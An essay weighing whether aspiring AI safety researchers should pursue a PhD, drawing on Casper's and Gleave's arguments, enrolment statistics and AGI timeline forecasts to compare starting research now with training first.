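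A commenter who had studied at Berkeley thought the average computer science PhD from Berkeley or MIT probably couldn't become a professor at a top-25 department, because departments hire so few people each year. Casper has since become an assistant professor at Harvard, but most students should probably give the chance of becoming a professor less weight than he did.

The same departments may also be poor places to *do* a PhD. Another commenter, who had been an undergraduate at Yale, said its computer science department attracted few top graduate students and the undergraduates were often stronger researchers. If labmates matter as much as Casper says, a student should be wary of doing a PhD in such a department, even if it might suit her later as a professor. She should also look beyond computer science, since some professors who work on AI safety are in statistics departments.

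### Gleave's case for a PhD

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave (2024) thinks the choice matters more, at least for people who want to become research leads. A research lead comes up with ideas, picks the best ones and decides how to respond to the results. Gleave estimates that this takes about five years to learn, and he thinks a PhD has a better record of teaching it than most alternatives. He did his own PhD at Berkeley under Stuart Russell and now runs FAR AI, an alignment research nonprofit (Foresight Institute, *Adam Gleave*).

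Casper's main argument for graduate school is that students get quick feedback from mentors. Testing an idea can take six months, while an experienced mentor can often tell right away whether it is promising. A student who proposes one idea a week could get roughly 25 such judgements, with the reasoning behind them, in the time it takes someone working alone to test one idea. She also gets three to five years of funding, which is enough to try two or more risky agendas, and an adviser whose reputation improves when she does well.

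Gleave thinks independent researchers usually lack this kind of mentor, and that most people need at least an hour with one every other week. Research engineers at companies learn to run experiments faster than PhD students do, but they mostly work on other people's ideas. So he would send someone who wants to be a very strong engineer directly to a good team, and he accepts that a PhD isn't the best preparation for most jobs in AI safety.

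Gleave and Casper disagree less than it first appears. Gleave also says that the best option on one path usually beats the typical option on another. He would probably choose an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit over a PhD in a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety. But Casper treats a university as one place among many, while Gleave thinks people who want to lead research should normally go to one unless they have a particularly good alternative.

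Several commenters on Gleave's post were less enthusiastic. One wrote that many PhD programs teach bad methods, reward writing that obscures more than it explains, and sometimes encourage fraud. Gleave agreed that such labs exist and told applicants to read a potential adviser's research closely and ask current students hard questions. But he thought that even an ordinary PhD teaches habits such as comparing results with a baseline and repeating experiments with different random seeds, which he often finds missing from safety research by people without that training. He had also seen plenty of students with flawed advisers turn out fine, though he acknowledged that universities may have admitted people who would have done well anyway.

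Another commenter, with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, estimated that students spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes. Over five years, that is less than three weeks of practice at the skill Gleave cares about most. The estimate is one person's guess from a different field, and the commenter said a lot depends on the adviser. Gleave's questions about an adviser are a sensible check. They cover the adviser's ability as a researcher and mentor, their interest in AI safety, and how much freedom students get to choose projects.

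The personal objections are harder to answer. PhD students often become depressed, earn little, and advise others against doing a PhD. Gleave enjoyed his own and thinks much of the strain comes from learning to lead research, which is hard outside a PhD too. He suggests first trying a thesis or a short job as a research assistant. That seems right, and a student who hates it has a good reason not to go on to a PhD, even if one might have helped her research.

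### Applying later

Casper advises that people can apply later, provided they keep doing research-related work. Gleave specifies that the job should let them publish and put them near someone who can write a strong recommendation letter. Assistant jobs in academic labs are good for both, while a well-paid industry job may offer neither. He writes that starting a PhD feels like getting richer after college but means a massive pay cut after industry, so he suggests living on a fairly strict budget in the meantime.

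Competition has also increased. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers North American computing departments, found that the number of newly admitted doctoral students in computer science fell by 15% in 2025. The association also counted 78% more applications to computing PhDs in 2025 than in 2022. Applications from international students rose from 15,469 to 29,071, and those from domestic students rose from 4,444 to 6,419. The number of applicants may have grown less, because some people may have applied to more places. Still, a student who turned down a place in 2022 would probably have had worse odds of admission in 2025.

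The recent fall in US graduate enrolment in computer science seems to come mostly from master's programmes. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programs falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that graduate programmes in the subject lost 27.1% of their students in two years, but this figure comes from preliminary data and combines master's and doctoral students. According to the Taulbee survey, total enrolment in computer science master's programmes dropped by roughly 26% in 2025 alone. Across all subjects, the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) puts the decline in fall 2026 at 3.7% for master's students and 0.5% for doctoral students.

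Immigration policy probably explains a good deal of the decline, though the headline blames AI. NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) gives federal figures for science, engineering and health together. From 2024 to 2025, the number of full-time master's students on temporary visas fell by about a quarter, while the number of US citizens and permanent residents rose by 7.5%. Visas can't explain the whole decline in computing, though, because enrolment in undergraduate programmes, where most students are American, fell by 18.4% over the two years that Business Standard covers.

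None of this shows that PhD programs have become easier to get into or less useful for safety research. Many of the missing students wanted a master's degree and then a software job, which is a different plan from the one Casper was writing about.

### How much time is left?

An open door is only useful if there is time to go through it. Kidd (2023), in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, offers a way to include this in the decision. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, thought that many newcomers adopted short timelines and dropped everything for urgent projects they weren't yet equipped to do. He suggests they write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and what they would do if they were certain of each date. They then estimate how much good each plan would do, multiply by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest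 result. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value, and the tilde means "roughly".)

Suppose a student gives the dates 2027, 2032 and 2042 probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. For 2027, she would join a research team immediately, which she scores at 2. For 2032, she would do a PhD, which she scores at 3, and for 2042, she would do a PhD and try to become a professor, which she scores at 4. The weighted scores are 0.4, 1.5 and 1.2, so she should do the PhD. If she changes the probabilities to 70%, 20% and 10%, the scores become 1.4, 0.6 and 0.4, and she should join the team.

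The method counts each plan only in the scenario it was made for, which slightly undervalues the PhD. Someone who works on safety from her first term does some good even if AGI arrives before she graduates. A commenter on Gleave's post made this point and gave Casper as an example. Kidd himself allows for blending the plans, and he warns people against adjusting their probabilities to justify what they already wanted to do.

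One of Kidd's commenters noted that people's forecasts kept moving earlier and advised planning for further shifts. The AI Futures Project's forecasts did move earlier in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers but no AI.

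Lifland and colleagues' biggest single piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also couldn't determine why their model from less than three months earlier had been so far off. Someone planning a career should take the forecast seriously without treating 2027 as a fixed date.

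If they are right, Casper's argument fails for a student who puts off safety research. She could apply this winter, start in autumn 2027 and leave in 2029, as he says. But by then AI might already be doing the research she was training for, and she couldn't get those two years back. The same is true if she spends two years in an unrelated software job before applying. How soon she begins useful work matters most, and a university lab may sometimes be the quickest place to start.

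Longer timelines are also plausible. The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, though he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. By transformative AI he means systems that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of scientific progress. A student who starts a five-year PhD in 2027 would have about six years as a research lead before Ord's median date.

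That may be plenty. A commenter on Gleave's post suggested that a PhD could plausibly triple the quality of a person's research. To see what that would be worth, we can assume that the student does nothing useful during the five years, that every later year counts equally, that her research stops mattering once transformative AI arrives, and that the risk of its arrival is the same each year.

- If there is a 50% chance of it arriving within ten years, she has a 71% chance of finishing first. The PhD then gives her about 2.1 times as much expected research as starting immediately.
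- If there is a 50% chance of it arriving within one year, she has a 3% chance of finishing first, and the PhD gives her about a tenth as much.

The two choices break even when that 50% point is a little over three years away. But the tripling is a guess, and people also learn on a good research team. If the PhD made her only 1.5 times as good as she would otherwise be, the break-even point would move to about eight and a half years.

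Work done sooner may also count for more. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, an EA Forum post, argues that most people should focus on short timelines because their work would have more leverage if timelines are short. Fewer people are working on the problem now, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. On this view, a student should give extra weight to starting soon even if she thinks Ord's date is more likely.

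She can wait to see her offers before choosing. Gleave recommends exploring a PhD and other jobs in parallel, and she can ask each potential supervisor how soon she could start on safety research. Gleave thinks it is fine for new PhD students to begin with projects unrelated to safety while they learn to run experiments. That is reasonable if she has until 2038, but a poor use of her first year if AI may replace the best human researchers before that year ends.
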